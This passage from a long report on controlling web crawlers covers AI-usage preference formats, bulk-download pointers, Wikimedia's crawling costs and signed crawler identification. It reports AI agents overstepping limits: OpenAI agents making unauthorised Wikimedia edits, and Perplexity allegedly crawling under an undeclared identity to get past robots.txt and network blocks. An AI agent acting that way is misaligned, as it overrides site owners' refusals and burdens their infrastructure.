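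A crawler has to fetch a page, or at least its headers, to see the tags. Publishers can use the tags to refuse a use but not to allow one, so their permission for search stays unstated. It is also unclear whether the tags cover grounding. DeviantArt wrote about datasets and training, but an owner who writes "noai" may well mean chatbots too, and no standards body has defined the tags to settle the question.

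### Grouping crawlers by purpose

Two other proposals would have kept the idea of a rule for a crawler and named the crawler's purpose instead of its operator. Jimenez (2024), in *Robots.txt update proposal*, wanted training crawlers to have names ending in "-ai", so that a site could address all of them with one pattern:

```
User-Agent: .*?-ai$
Disallow: /
```

Jimenez, who works at Ericsson, was responding to a Microsoft draft on the IETF's site that added two lines, DisallowAITraining and AllowAITraining. He objected that they duplicate Disallow and Allow. But the Microsoft lines control how a page is used after it is fetched, which a crawler name can't do. His scheme treats grounding as ordinary crawling, and it fails if one crawler collects pages for both search and training. It also depends on companies renaming their crawlers, since names such as GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot don't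 fit the pattern. Kelley's token also puts a purpose on the User-Agent line, but it doesn't require companies to rename their crawlers.

W3C's *Update robots.txt standards Community Group*, which closed in December 2024, proposed making robots.txt opt-in. A line such as "Agent-group: searchengines" would admit every search crawler without permitting AI uses. Crawlers would have to treat a site that gave no instructions as not having opted in. The group also thought AI crawlers might need a further instruction requiring citation, similar to the publisher's condition on grounding.

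The opt-in addresses a fair complaint about training, that companies shouldn't treat silence as consent. But it would harm search, because every search engine that complied would drop from its results any site whose owner never wrote the new lines, including abandoned sites with useful pages.

The similarly named llms.txt is a text file that helps AI tools find a site's content. Cloudflare's documentation, for example, gives the address of its llms.txt and recommends using the file to discover all the available pages. The file neither grants nor refuses permission, so a company cannot cite it as consent to training, and a site that wants to refuse a use has to do so elsewhere.

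The table shows how much of the publisher's wish each format can carry.

| Format | What a crawler must read | Search allowed | Training refused | Grounding only with a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-Usage | robots.txt and headers | Yes | Yes | No, only yes or no |
| Shared token | robots.txt | No | Yes | No |
| Content Signals | robots.txt | Yes | Yes | Unclear, with a field still in testing |
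| RSL | A licence file, found through robots.txt, a header or the page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TDMRep | tdmrep.json, headers and documents | Assumed | Yes | No, only an address to ask |
| noai | Every page or its headers | No | Yes | No |

### Labels that look alike

Keller and Thomson allow other formats to express AIPREF's preferences if someone defines a clear mapping in both directions. The mapping doesn't have to be complete. Matching labels by name doesn't work, because most categories have different boundaries.

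| Label | Closest AIPREF category | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| search (Content Signals, RSL) | Search | AIPREF's category also allows training models for search |
| ai-train (Content Signals, RSL) | AI training | Covers all AI models, including spam filters |
| ai-input (Content Signals, RSL) | AI use | Covers all AI models, and pages that the user supplies |
| ai-index (RSL) | None, unless the index serves search | AIPREF has no category for storing pages |
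| ai-all (RSL) | AI training and AI use together | Also covers AI uses that nobody has listed |
| all (RSL) | None | AIPREF dropped its category for all automated processing |
| use (Content Signals) | None | Limits storage and output |
| tdm-reservation | AI training | Covers automated analysis in general |
| noai, noml | AI training | No agreed definition |

The most consequential false match is in the most common Content Signals line, "search=yes, ai-train=no". Cloudflare defines ai-train as training any AI model, with no exception for search, so a search company that trains a ranking model on a page with this line goes against the site's preference. Somebody might translate the line into AIPREF's labels as "search=y, train-ai=n". In AIPREF, permission for search overrides the refusal, so the translated line permits the same training that the original refused. Most owners who allow search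 would probably accept this change.

The labels ai-input and ai-use cover different activities. A spam filter that reads a page is an AI model, so ai-input covers it, but ai-use doesn't because the filter isn't generative. Uploading an article to a chatbot is ai-input on the plain wording, but AIPREF excludes it because the user supplied the article. A search engine that ranks pages with a generative model is feeding them to an AI model, so "ai-input=no" refuses this, but under AIPREF permission for search covers it.

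Translating "ai-input=no" into "ai-use=n" therefore loses part of the refusal. The reverse is worse, because the site's owner would appear to refuse things they never mentioned. A tool that converts preferences between formats should report these cases instead of picking the nearest label.

Cloudflare tried to close part of the gap a week after its launch. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, set out the three signals and proposed adopting AIPREF's definition of search at the time, which applied whatever other preferences a site stated. That would have removed the conflict over ranking models. But the draft also placed the signals inside the category for automated processing, which AIPREF soon abandoned, and the draft expired in April 2026.

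### Several formats on one site

A site can use all these formats at once, and their statements may disagree. Each format has rules for its own conflicts:

- In AIPREF, a refusal from any source wins.
- In RSL, the more specific licence wins, and if two still conflict, the client must follow the most restrictive combination.
- In TDMRep, the value closest to the document wins.
- In Content Signals, the published policy has no rule for two lines that disagree. IPTC's monitoring tool uses the last one.

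These rules can produce opposite results. Suppose a museum refuses training across its site but sends a permission with one image. If the refusal is in tdmrep.json and the permission is in a TDMRep header, the permission applies. If both are written as Content-Usage, the refusal applies. If the refusal is written as Content-Usage and the permission as TDMRep, neither document has a rule for which takes precedence. A company that reads both could apply AIPREF's default and follow the refusal, because Keller and Thomson intend that default for statements obtained by different methods. It would first have to decide that "tdm-reservation: 0" means "train-ai=y".

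A company may never discover the conflict, because it sees only the formats it has chosen to implement. For example, Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, as documented on 8 October 2026, contains "ai-train=no" and named groups that block GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Google-Extended and several others. It has no group for the shared token, which Kelley proposed three weeks later, and no name that refers to Microsoft's AI training. If Microsoft looks only for the token and its own page tags, it will find no refusal in this file, though Cloudflare could fix that by adding two lines.

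The rule that any refusal wins therefore protects a site only against companies that read many formats. A company that supports one format finds fewer refusals than a company that supports five, and can truthfully report that it follows every preference it sees. Reading all the formats takes work. IPTC's tool scans robots.txt, looks for separate files, and checks the response headers of both articles and images and the tags on each page. One of the separate files, trust.txt, also lets a site refuse AI training.

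Owners can reduce the risk by repeating their preference in several formats, and software can do this for them. Cloudflare already generates robots.txt lines from a few dashboard settings, and a publishing system could do the same. The software would have to translate the preference accurately into each format, or the formats would contradict each other.

### A price or a plain answer

The case for licence terms is that many publishers would accept AI uses in return for money, credit or visits. If they can only say yes or no, they have to refuse uses they would have sold, and AI companies never learn that they were open to an offer. Crowell's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes the lack of an effective standard way to license online content as a pressing problem for both sides. Small sites can't negotiate with each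 AI company as large publishers can, but they can copy one of the ready-made files in RSL's *Getting Started*, including one that directs companies to a collective licence.

Payment terms are much more work for the recipient to follow than a plain refusal. To follow a refusal, a company stores one value for each use and skips the page. An RSL licence requires it to decide whether it counts as a commercial or educational user, work out which country's terms apply, pay, send reports and check for changes. If it cannot comply with a reporting requirement, it must treat the activity as unlicensed. Some companies will find it cheaper to leave the site out, which may be worse for the owner than a free link. Others will ignore the file, in which case the price has no effect unless the server withholds the page or the law requires a licence.

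The link condition is easier to meet than the prices. A company that grounds an answer knows which page it retrieved, so its software can add the link, and anybody can check that the link is there. Payment per answer requires deciding how much each page contributed, which the site cannot see. I think AIPREF's vocabulary should include a simple way to write "grounding only with a link", while prices belong in a separate file. Keller and Thomson leave room for the link condition as a later extension.

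TDMRep already combines the two approaches sensibly, with one value that any crawler can read and an address for anyone who wants to negotiate. A publisher can get a similar result by putting "train-ai=n" or the shared token in robots.txt next to a License line. AIPREF's draft supports this arrangement because it allows an agreement to override a stated refusal.

A tool could read the licence file, find that it permits ai-train for a fee, and record "train-ai=y" without the fee, so that paid permission would appear to be free. The RSL specification could prevent this by requiring software that cannot process the payment terms to treat the use as refused.

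## Sending crawlers to a bulk download

Some site owners accept any use of their pages but want less crawling. They would rather offer a bulk download of the whole site, but robots.txt gives them no way to announce one.

### What crawling costs Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, has published detailed figures on the cost of serving crawlers. It keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres close to its readers, so popular articles cost little to serve. An article that nobody has opened for a while has to come from a core data centre, which costs much more. A larger share of crawlers' requests reach the core data centres because crawlers go through everything, while people tend to read the same articles.

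Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of Wikimedia's expensive traffic. By those figures, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. They also reported that the bandwidth Wikimedia uses for images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, which they attributed largely to programs that collect pictures for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million files.

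The growth leaves less spare capacity for busy days. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his Wikipedia article drew 2.8 million views in a day, which Wikimedia could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly. Crawlers had already taken up some of the spare capacity before this surge in human traffic.

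The 35% is probably an underestimate. According to heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*, a new analysis showed that some visits Wikimedia had counted as human came from bots built to avoid detection. Some of the load is also duplication. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller's slides for an IETF meeting, notes that several teams at one large company may take the same data because nobody there sees all the company's traffic.

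In October 2026, Wikimedia said that "rogue" OpenAI agents had visited millions of its pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). The traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the query service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. The agents also made unauthorised edits, so a notice asking them to use a bulk download probably would not have diverted them.

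### Packages that already exist

Wikimedia already offers its text in bulk. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* lists monthly exports of every public wiki, in the source code that editors type. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, supplies the articles as readers see them, and anyone with a free account can download its regular snapshots. To share capacity, the foundation allows each internet address three connections at a time. In the first general rule of its robot policy, the foundation asks bot operators to consider these packages before they make live requests.

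Commons has no such package. HaeB, a Wikipedia editor who commented under the article by Mueller and colleagues, pointed out that there had been no public copy of its media files for over a decade, so demand was growing where Wikimedia offered no alternative to crawling. The robot policy lets a crawler open two connections to the media server and download at 25 megabits per second, and HaeB wondered how long a full copy would take at that rate. A crawler at the limit can download 270 GB a day, or 99 TB a year. If the average file is 4 MB, the library holds 576 TB and a full copy takes nearly six years, so a company that wants all of it has little reason to stay within the limit.

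A Wikimedia product manager replied that the foundation was considering media packages or rate-limited access, and that building packages was "a non-trivial amount of work". The foundation's researchers had wanted to release two image datasets in 2023, but the foundation postponed the release because it had trouble hosting files of that size.

arXiv, the repository of scientific papers, forbids indiscriminate automated downloading from its main site and runs a separate server for programs. A harvester can ask for the descriptions of only those papers that have changed since a given date. The papers themselves are in large archive files on Amazon's cloud storage, with a list that gives each file's size, its checksum (a short code that reveals whether a download is damaged) and the first and last paper inside. Amazon bills the downloader for the transfer.

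OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map of the world, publishes its whole database every week as a "planet file". It also issues sequentially numbered files of changes every minute, hour and day, so a program can use the last number it processed to identify the files it is missing. The project reserves its live editing interface for people who edit the map and sends bulk users to the planet file.

All three organisations give these directions on help pages written for people. A crawler that follows links across millions of sites will not act on a paragraph of English, even if it fetches the page.

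### No pointer in the drafts

AIPREF's two drafts contain neither a bulk-download category nor a pointer to a package. Of the forty messages the IETF lists for the AIPREF mailing list between 26 August and 6 November 2026, none has a subject line about bulk copies.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist who runs his own web server, came close to proposing a pointer when the IETF set the group up (Madhavapeddy, 2025, *The AIETF arrives, and not a moment too soon*). He would like AI developers to train on his writing, but more than 90% of his site's traffic is automated and he pays for the bandwidth. He had found robots.txt too blunt to slow down thousands of crawlers, and had written his own software to do it. He would prefer to put an archive of the whole site, including images and source text, in some shared place where the downloads cost him nothing. He didn't because "we don't seem to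 have a common protocol to map URLs to static archives".

He planned to raise such ideas on the AIPREF mailing list, but the group's drafts include none of them. In *AI, Robots.txt*, a paper for the IAB's workshop, Jiménez and Arkko (2024) had already argued more generally for easier access to training material as well as a way to opt out. But the workshop's proposals to the IETF all concerned preferences.

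### Four precedents

Madhavapeddy's missing protocol largely exists, though it was made for libraries. Four older mechanisms each supply part of what a pointer would need.

The simplest option is the Sitemap line, which since 2007 has let site owners put the address of a sitemap in robots.txt. The line sits outside any group, so it applies to every crawler. A sitemap lists up to 50,000 page addresses, each with an optional date of last change. A crawler can compare these dates with its own records and fetch only the pages that have changed, though it still fetches them one at a time.

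ResourceSync, which the standards body NISO and the Open Archives Initiative published in 2014, extends the sitemap format to packages. A program that wants a copy of a collection goes through these steps:

1. It reads a file at a fixed address on the site, which leads to a list of what the site offers.
2. It follows the list to the resource dump, a document with the addresses of one or more ZIP files, their sizes and the date of the copy.
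3. It downloads the ZIP files. Each contains a manifest that matches every file inside to its original web address and can include a checksum.
4. On later visits it takes only the change dumps, ZIP files of whatever changed between two dates. Their manifests mark each item as created, updated or deleted.

An entry in a change dump looks like this:

```xml
<url>
  <loc>https://example.org/bulk/changes-2026-11.zip</loc>
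  <rs:md type="application/zip" length="4000000000"
         from="2026-11-01T00:00:00Z" until="2026-12-01T00:00:00Z"/>
</url>
```

The manifest in step 3 is the mapping from URLs to archives that Madhavapeddy wanted. The weak point is how crawlers discover the bulk download. A ResourceSync list of pages is also a valid sitemap, so robots.txt can point to it. But a search engine that followed a Sitemap line to a resource dump would treat the ZIP file as another page to index.

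schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling what is on a web page, has a type for datasets. A publisher can state a dataset's licence and date, and give the address and format of each downloadable file. Dataset search engines use these labels. But the label sits on the page about the dataset, which a crawler has to find first, and it has no way to state that the file replaces a set of ordinary pages.

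The last precedent is bulk access through hosting companies and publishing software. GitHub lets anyone copy a public software project with its full history in one operation, then download only later changes. WordPress sites return up to 100 posts per request as structured data, so a site with 5 million posts could deliver them all in 50,000 requests. In September 2025 Cloudflare announced an index for its customers' sites that would include a bulk transfer interface and notices of changed pages. With interfaces like these, small site owners don't have to build packages themselves, since the host already holds the content. A crawler still has to know which host or software a site uses.

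### What a pointer has to state

| Item | What goes wrong without it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Crawlers never find the package | Sitemap line |
| Date of the copy | They cannot tell whether they already have it | ResourceSync |
| Coverage | They cannot tell which pages they may skip | arXiv's first and last paper |
| Format | They download something they cannot read | schema.org, ResourceSync |
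| Checksum | They keep a damaged copy | arXiv, OpenStreetMap |
| Changes since the last copy | They download everything again each month | OpenStreetMap, ResourceSync |
| Usage preference | They cannot tell whether they may train on it | Content-Usage header |

A statement of what the bulk download contains is easy to overlook but probably matters most. Without one, crawlers have no reason to fetch fewer pages from the site.

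Most of these items change with every new copy, so they belong in a separate file, with only that file's address in robots.txt. The line below is an illustration that no standards body has defined and no crawler reads.

```
Bulk-Download: https://example.org/bulk/index.json
```

The file at that address might read:

```json
{
  "covers": ["/articles/"],
  "omits": ["/articles/agency/"],
  "format": "application/warc",
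  "full": {
    "url": "https://example.org/bulk/full-2026-11-01.warc.gz",
    "as-of": "2026-11-01T00:00:00Z",
    "bytes": 80000000000,
    "sha256": "5d41..."
  },
  "changes": [{
    "url": "https://example.org/bulk/changes-2026-11.warc.gz",
    "from": "2026-11-01T00:00:00Z",
    "until": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
    "deleted": "https://example.org/bulk/deleted-2026-11.txt",
    "sha256": "a94f..."
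  }],
  "usage": "search=y, train-ai=y"
}
```

A crawler that could parse the line would download the full copy once, check it, and then download each month's changes. It would skip everything under /articles/ except the agency material and keep crawling the rest of the site as before.

Web archives use the WARC format, which stores each page with its address and the headers the server sent. It suits bulk downloads because a Content-Usage header on a single article would stay with that article inside the package.

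### The arithmetic

A full crawl of a site with 5 million pages of 80 kB each transfers 400 GB. If 20 crawlers each fetch every page once a month, the site serves 240 full crawls a year. That is 1.2 billion requests and 96 TB, or an average of about 38 requests per second.

Suppose the same pages compress to an 80 GB package and 5% of them change each month, which makes a 4 GB change file. In a year, each of the 20 crawlers downloads the package once and 11 change files. Together they make 240 downloads, totaling about 2.5 TB.

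This comparison overstates the package's advantage, because well-built crawlers don't fetch everything again. In a conditional request, a crawler sends the date or version code of the copy it holds. If the page hasn't changed, the server replies "not modified" without sending it again. Servers can also compress ordinary pages about as well as they compress an archive. The table assumes five-to-one compression and half a kilobyte for each "not modified" reply.

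| Method | Requests a year | Data a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full crawls | 1.2 billion | 96 TB |
| Full crawls, compressed | 1.2 billion | 19 TB |
| Conditional requests | 1.2 billion | 13 TB |
| Conditional requests, compressed | 1.2 billion | 3 TB |
| Changed pages only, from a sitemap with reliable dates, compressed | 155 million | 2.5 TB |
| Package and change files | 240 | 2.5 TB |

Careful crawling therefore transfers almost as few bytes as downloading the package, but the package still takes fewer requests. A server that has to look up or rebuild a page to tell whether it has changed does most of the work even when it doesn't send the page, and Wikimedia's resource-intensive traffic is of this kind.

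Anyone who finds a package too much trouble could use a sitemap with accurate dates instead. This would remove seven eighths of the requests (see the sitemap row), using a line that crawlers have understood for almost twenty years.

Someone else can also make the package, as Common Crawl already does for much of the web with a crawler that pauses between requests. If one shared crawler visited the site in the example every month and the 20 companies took their copies from its archive, the site would serve 60 million requests and 4.8 TB without building anything. But the site's owner can't decide how many pages the archive collects or when, and a crawl of the whole web rarely includes every page of a large site.

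### Closing the pages and opening the package

A site can already set up the permissions for a package with existing syntax, though it can't announce the package. An owner who welcomes AI training but not the traffic could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /bulk/
```

These three crawlers may fetch the package and nothing else. Search crawlers follow other groups and still see the whole site. When a crawler requests the package, the server sends the permission with it:

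```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/warc
Content-Usage: train-ai=y
```

If the owner also has a general "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" line in that group, the refusal in that line overrides the header, so the package needs a separate line, "Content-Usage: /bulk/ train-ai=y".

An owner who wants the package used for training should leave out the shared training token. Every page in the package keeps its original address, so if a group for the token refuses training everywhere except under /bulk/, a company that looks up each address before training would find the refusal. Disallow already keeps the crawlers off the pages.

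### Crawlers that never look

Wikimedia's experience is the best evidence that download packages alone do not stop crawling. Birgit Mueller, replying to HaeB, said that crawlers scrape content even when it is available through the packages or Wikimedia Enterprise. They also scrape Wikimedia's code servers, where anyone can copy a whole project with one command. In her view, companies in a growing industry want one tool that works on every site, not a special method for Wikimedia. She agreed that media packages could help researchers and volunteer developers.

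The developer Simon Willison, writing for startups that run their own crawlers, thinks there is "really no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia when it offers so many bulk downloads (Willison 2025). He is right as a matter of manners, but a team that crawls a million sites would have to write and maintain special code for Wikipedia, while the team's crawler already works and Wikimedia pays for the extra requests. Habit also plays a part. At a Wikimedia hackathon session in 2025, 15 to 25 people raised their hands when the presenters asked who used crawlers in their own projects, according to the notes in Wikimedia's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*.

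Neither HaeB nor Mueller had figures for how much of the load came from crawlers that could have used a package. The growth in media traffic fits HaeB's explanation and the scraping of text and code fits Mueller's, so the two may well be describing different crawlers. A standard pointer would help with the crawlers Mueller describes in a way that Wikimedia's help pages cannot, because a company would write the code once and use it on every site that had the pointer.

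A bulk download would also spare companies that want to crawl considerately from having to guess a server's rate limit. Ludwig and Desai, in *IBM Use-case, Experiences, and Position Statement for AI-CONTROL*, list servers with unpublished rate limits among the difficulties IBM meets when it collects public data.

Search engines have a different reason to keep crawling, because they cannot trust a site to describe its own content accurately. Hardie recalls that in the 1990s sites described their content very generously to attract visitors. Engineers later specified a system in which cooperating servers would use descriptions supplied by sites to direct searches, but by then search engines had turned to crawling everything themselves, so the approach was niche. A package has the same weakness, since its owner could fill it with text that no visitor ever sees. A search engine, or an AI developer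 worried about planted text, would therefore have to compare a sample with the live pages, which takes thousands of requests rather than millions.

### Old copies and missing parts

A monthly package is fine for training a model that takes months to build, but much less useful for grounding, since a chatbot that answers from November's copy will miss a correction made on 3 December. Publishing a file of changes every minute, as OpenStreetMap does, would solve this, but few publishers have the software to do it. A news site would probably do best to offer its archive as a package, leave the last month's articles to ordinary crawling, and use the dates in the pointer to mark where the package ends and crawling begins.

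Packages also leave things out. Wikipedia's free export is in wikitext, which contains templates, short codes that Wikipedia's software expands into tables, dates or warnings. Developers who use the export have to expand the templates themselves or lose that text. The rendered copies from Enterprise avoid this problem. Missing images are a bigger gap because on most sites they take up many times more space than the text, and the 80 GB in the example covers only pages.

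Other people's rights limit what an owner can put in the package. A newspaper's licence for an agency photograph may let it show the picture beside an article but not hand out copies in bulk. arXiv has this problem with entire papers, because its standard licence lets arXiv distribute a paper but gives nobody else permission to republish it. Its bulk files make the papers easy to copy but don't settle what people may do with the copies. The "omits" field in the illustration is for such material, but to use it the owner must know which pages contain that material, and on an old site finding them can be more work than making the package.

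### After the copy has left

A site owner has no more control over a downloaded package than over crawled pages, and the package is complete, tidy and easy to pass on. In *Web Crawlers and Privacy*, an early call for a richer robots.txt, Narayanan and Warden wanted sites to be able to allow the crawling of a few pages while forbidding large-scale collection. They were concerned about personal information, which people may not mind strangers seeing a page at a time but do not expect anyone to gather and link. A forum or genealogy site that packages its pages gathers this information for everyone who downloads them, so a package is a poor idea for such sites, whatever it saves.

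A crawler that revisits a deleted page receives an error and can drop its copy, but someone who downloaded last year's package won't learn of the deletion unless they also download the later changes. ResourceSync marks such pages as "deleted", which solves the problem for recipients who keep downloading changes. A company that downloads the package once and never returns keeps the page, as it would after a single crawl.

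The preference can also be lost, as it is when someone reposts a photograph. Articles lose the package's Content-Usage header when a recipient unpacks and shares them. The headers stored in a WARC file preserve the preference only if the owner had set one on each page and the recipient keeps the articles in that format.

The effects of popular packages are also hard to measure. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web traffic, AI bots and open data* (2026) says the centre measures use of humanitarian datasets mainly by traffic to sites such as HDX, its data exchange, and that AI bots have made those figures harder to interpret. If packages were mirrored, the owner would lose even this information about the copies, because it can't see downloads from other people's servers.

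### Who pays

Cloud providers commonly list outgoing traffic at nine cents a gigabyte. At that price, the 96 TB of full crawls would cost the example site about $8,600 a year, and the packages would cost about $220. It would be odd for a hobbyist to pay even $220 so that 20 companies can have the content. arXiv's arrangement, where the downloader pays for the transfer, is the fairest existing one and needs no contract. Mirrors and peer-to-peer downloads, which OpenStreetMap also uses, spread the cost among the people who want the data.

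Wikimedia has gone further and sells a service, Wikimedia Enterprise. Datta (2026), in *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*, a guide for Wikipedia's editors, lists goals of moving more commercial bots to the service and halving the time engineers spend fighting scrapers. The foundation has signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, among others. *Mining the commons* grants that these deals can be read as overdue cost recovery, but finds them "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the old practice of fencing off shared land for private gain. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA*, uses the same word for the pressure that AI companies' demand puts on web archives, free software repositories and open science collections.

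So far Wikimedia has kept its free packages of text, which weakens the charge of enclosure. HaeB is concerned about the media files. If Wikimedia blocks mass downloading from Commons without offering a package instead, nobody can make a complete copy and start again elsewhere. Wikimedia's principles give everyone the right to do this for any purpose, as protection in case the foundation goes wrong. A free yearly package of images would keep that promise, and the foundation could still sell fresher copies.

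Crawler operators will pay for access or use a free package only if crawling the live site is less attractive, so Wikimedia has begun to tighten its limits on crawling. But Petrillo and Müller note that "anyone can pretend to be 'AIbot'", so a limit meant for one careless company may also affect researchers and volunteers.

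## Identifying crawlers and refusing them

Every preference format, from a Disallow line to an RSL licence, is a request that a crawler's operator can ignore. A site owner who wants to enforce a rule has to refuse to serve the page. To refuse some crawlers and admit others, the owner has to identify each one.

A crawler gives its name in the User-Agent header, a line of text that its programmer writes and any other program can copy. False names hurt honest operators as well as sites, because a site owner who sees too many requests from "GPTBot" may block OpenAI for traffic that somebody else sent.

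### Checking a name against an address

A program can give any name in its request, but it must use an internet address where it can receive the reply, so sites can check the name against the address.

Some operators publish the IP address ranges their crawlers use, so a server can check each request's address against the list. *Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kuehlewind and Kohn, 2026) recommends that all operators publish their ranges in the same JSON format and link to the list from the page that describes the crawler, so that software can find the list and keep it current.

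A reverse DNS lookup works without a list. DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into addresses, can also turn an address back into a name. When a request claims to come from Googlebot, the server can check in three steps:

1. It looks up the name recorded for the request's address.
2. It checks that the name ends in a domain Google has documented, such as googlebot.com.
3. It looks up that name in the ordinary direction and checks that it leads back to the same address.

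The check depends on its last step because whoever holds a block of addresses can record any name for them, but only Google decides which addresses a googlebot.com name leads to.

Both checks suit a company with its own network. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that they work less well for an operator that rents machines from a cloud company. The cloud company lists the addresses as its own, and although the operator lists them too, little ties them to the operator. Buying a block of addresses is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous holder. A new search company therefore finds it much harder than Google does to prove who it is.

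### Signing each request

Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, proposed a way for a crawler to prove its identity from any address. The IETF set up the Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025 (IESG, *WG Action*, 2025), and the group published the proposal as its own draft on 1 September 2026.

The crawler's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests. It publishes the public key, with which anyone can check a signature but nobody can make one. The method of signing, HTTP Message Signatures, is already an IETF standard. A signed request looks like this, with the long values shortened and one header split over several lines:

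```
GET /articles/storm.html HTTP/1.1
Host: news.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://crawler.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;
    keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:gHzpLNeH...:
```

The signature covers the site's host name ("@authority"), the address where the operator publishes its keys, the signature's start and expiry times, the key's identifier, and a tag that marks the scheme. Here the signature lasts five minutes. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours.

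The server, or a delivery network in front of it, then does the following:

1. It fetches the operator's key directory, a file at a fixed path under https://crawler.example, unless it has a recent copy.
2. It picks the key in the directory that matches the identifier in the request.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with that key.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

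If all this succeeds, the server knows that the sender holds a key published at that address. It can then log, slow down, admit or block the address, as it would an IP address. The operator can change its keys without losing its reputation, because the address stays the same.

A failed check does not always count against the crawler. If the directory is offline, the request is "unverified", and Meunier and Major advise sites to treat that separately from an invalid signature. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, since most web requests have none, including nearly all those from people.

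Under this scheme, a signature that covers only the host name is valid for every page on that site until it expires, so anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it there. Operators can prevent this by also signing the path, but the draft does not require it. Operators also cannot cancel a stolen key immediately. They can remove it from the directory, but servers keep accepting it until their stored copies expire, which takes a day in the draft's example.

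### What a signature cannot show

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature does not show who runs the crawler, whether it is harmless, or whether the site has authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and start again with a new one. They designed the scheme for "honest clients that want to be recognised". It is therefore better for admitting crawlers than for keeping them out, because a site can be sure that nobody else is using a trusted crawler's name, but a crawler that the site refuses can stop signing.

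Signatures also do not map directly onto robots.txt, because a robots.txt group identifies a crawler by a name such as GPTBot, while a signature identifies it by a web address. Meunier and Major review the uses the working group has discussed, collected in the IETF's *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026), and find that most need only the address. Matching a crawler to a name in robots.txt also requires the server to confirm the domain behind the keys. Another draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which an operator states its crawler's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Such a file could link the address to the name in robots.txt.

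No signature can show what the operator will do with the page. A crawler can sign an extra header that states its purpose, and an early version of the draft had a purpose field in its example that was later removed. A signed statement of purpose would still be useful because the operator could not easily deny making it, but the site owner would need another way to check whether it was true.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

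In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, of crawling under a false identity. Corral, Singhal and colleagues say in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Cloudflare customers had disallowed Perplexity's two declared crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them at the network, but Perplexity could still reach their pages.

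To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, closed them to all crawlers in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers. Cloudflare attributed 20 to 25 million requests a day to Perplexity's declared crawler and another 3 to 6 million to an undeclared one that presented itself as an ordinary browser. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher stopped after reading robots.txt, and also when it received a block page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

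Perplexity denied wrongdoing and said Cloudflare had mistaken an assistant acting on users' behalf for a malicious scraper, according to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*. It also said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a company that provides web browsers for AI agents. Perplexity said it sent BrowserBase fewer than 45,000 requests a day, PC Gamer reported, and suggested that Cloudflare had wanted publicity. iTnews notes that Cloudflare sells bot management and so has a commercial interest.

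The two companies were partly arguing about different things. If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, its share of the disputed traffic was at most 1.5%, and Cloudflare's figure was far too high. That would not explain why somebody fetched pages from the new domains after Cloudflare asked Perplexity questions. Perplexity's point about assistants is a better explanation, since robots.txt arguably does not cover a fetch made for one user. But the owners had also blocked Perplexity at the network level. A company that believes its assistant deserves access can say so openly, and has no good reason to hide the assistant's identity.

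Signatures could show who sent such traffic if everyone involved signed. In Meunier and Major's example, an agent using a remote browser signs the request, and the browser company adds a second signature covering the agent's. The site could then tell Perplexity's requests through BrowserBase from those of BrowserBase's other customers.

### Stating the purpose

*Crawler best practices* is an individual draft from April 2026. Its authors list six practices that they say most large crawlers already follow:

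- obey robots.txt
- identify the crawler in the User-Agent header
- avoid disrupting the site
- use caching, so as not to fetch unchanged pages again
- publish the crawler's address ranges
- provide a page that explains how to block the crawler and what its operator does with the data

Under the most detailed practice, which covers disruption, crawlers should slow down when a server returns errors or takes longer to respond, visit at quiet times of day, and not bypass logins, paywalls or CAPTCHAs without the site owner's agreement.

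The draft is deliberately weaker than its headings suggest. One heading requires operators to explain how they use the data, but the text below it only recommends this, and the crawler's name should show its purpose only "as much as reasonably possible". Illyes and colleagues also allow research crawlers, and those working under a contract, to exempt themselves from any practice if they publish a reason. That helps scholars who study malware or privacy, who may need to see a site as an ordinary visitor does. But research status is self-declared, so a company could use the same exemption. The draft was due to expire on 23 October 2026.

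### One crawler for each use

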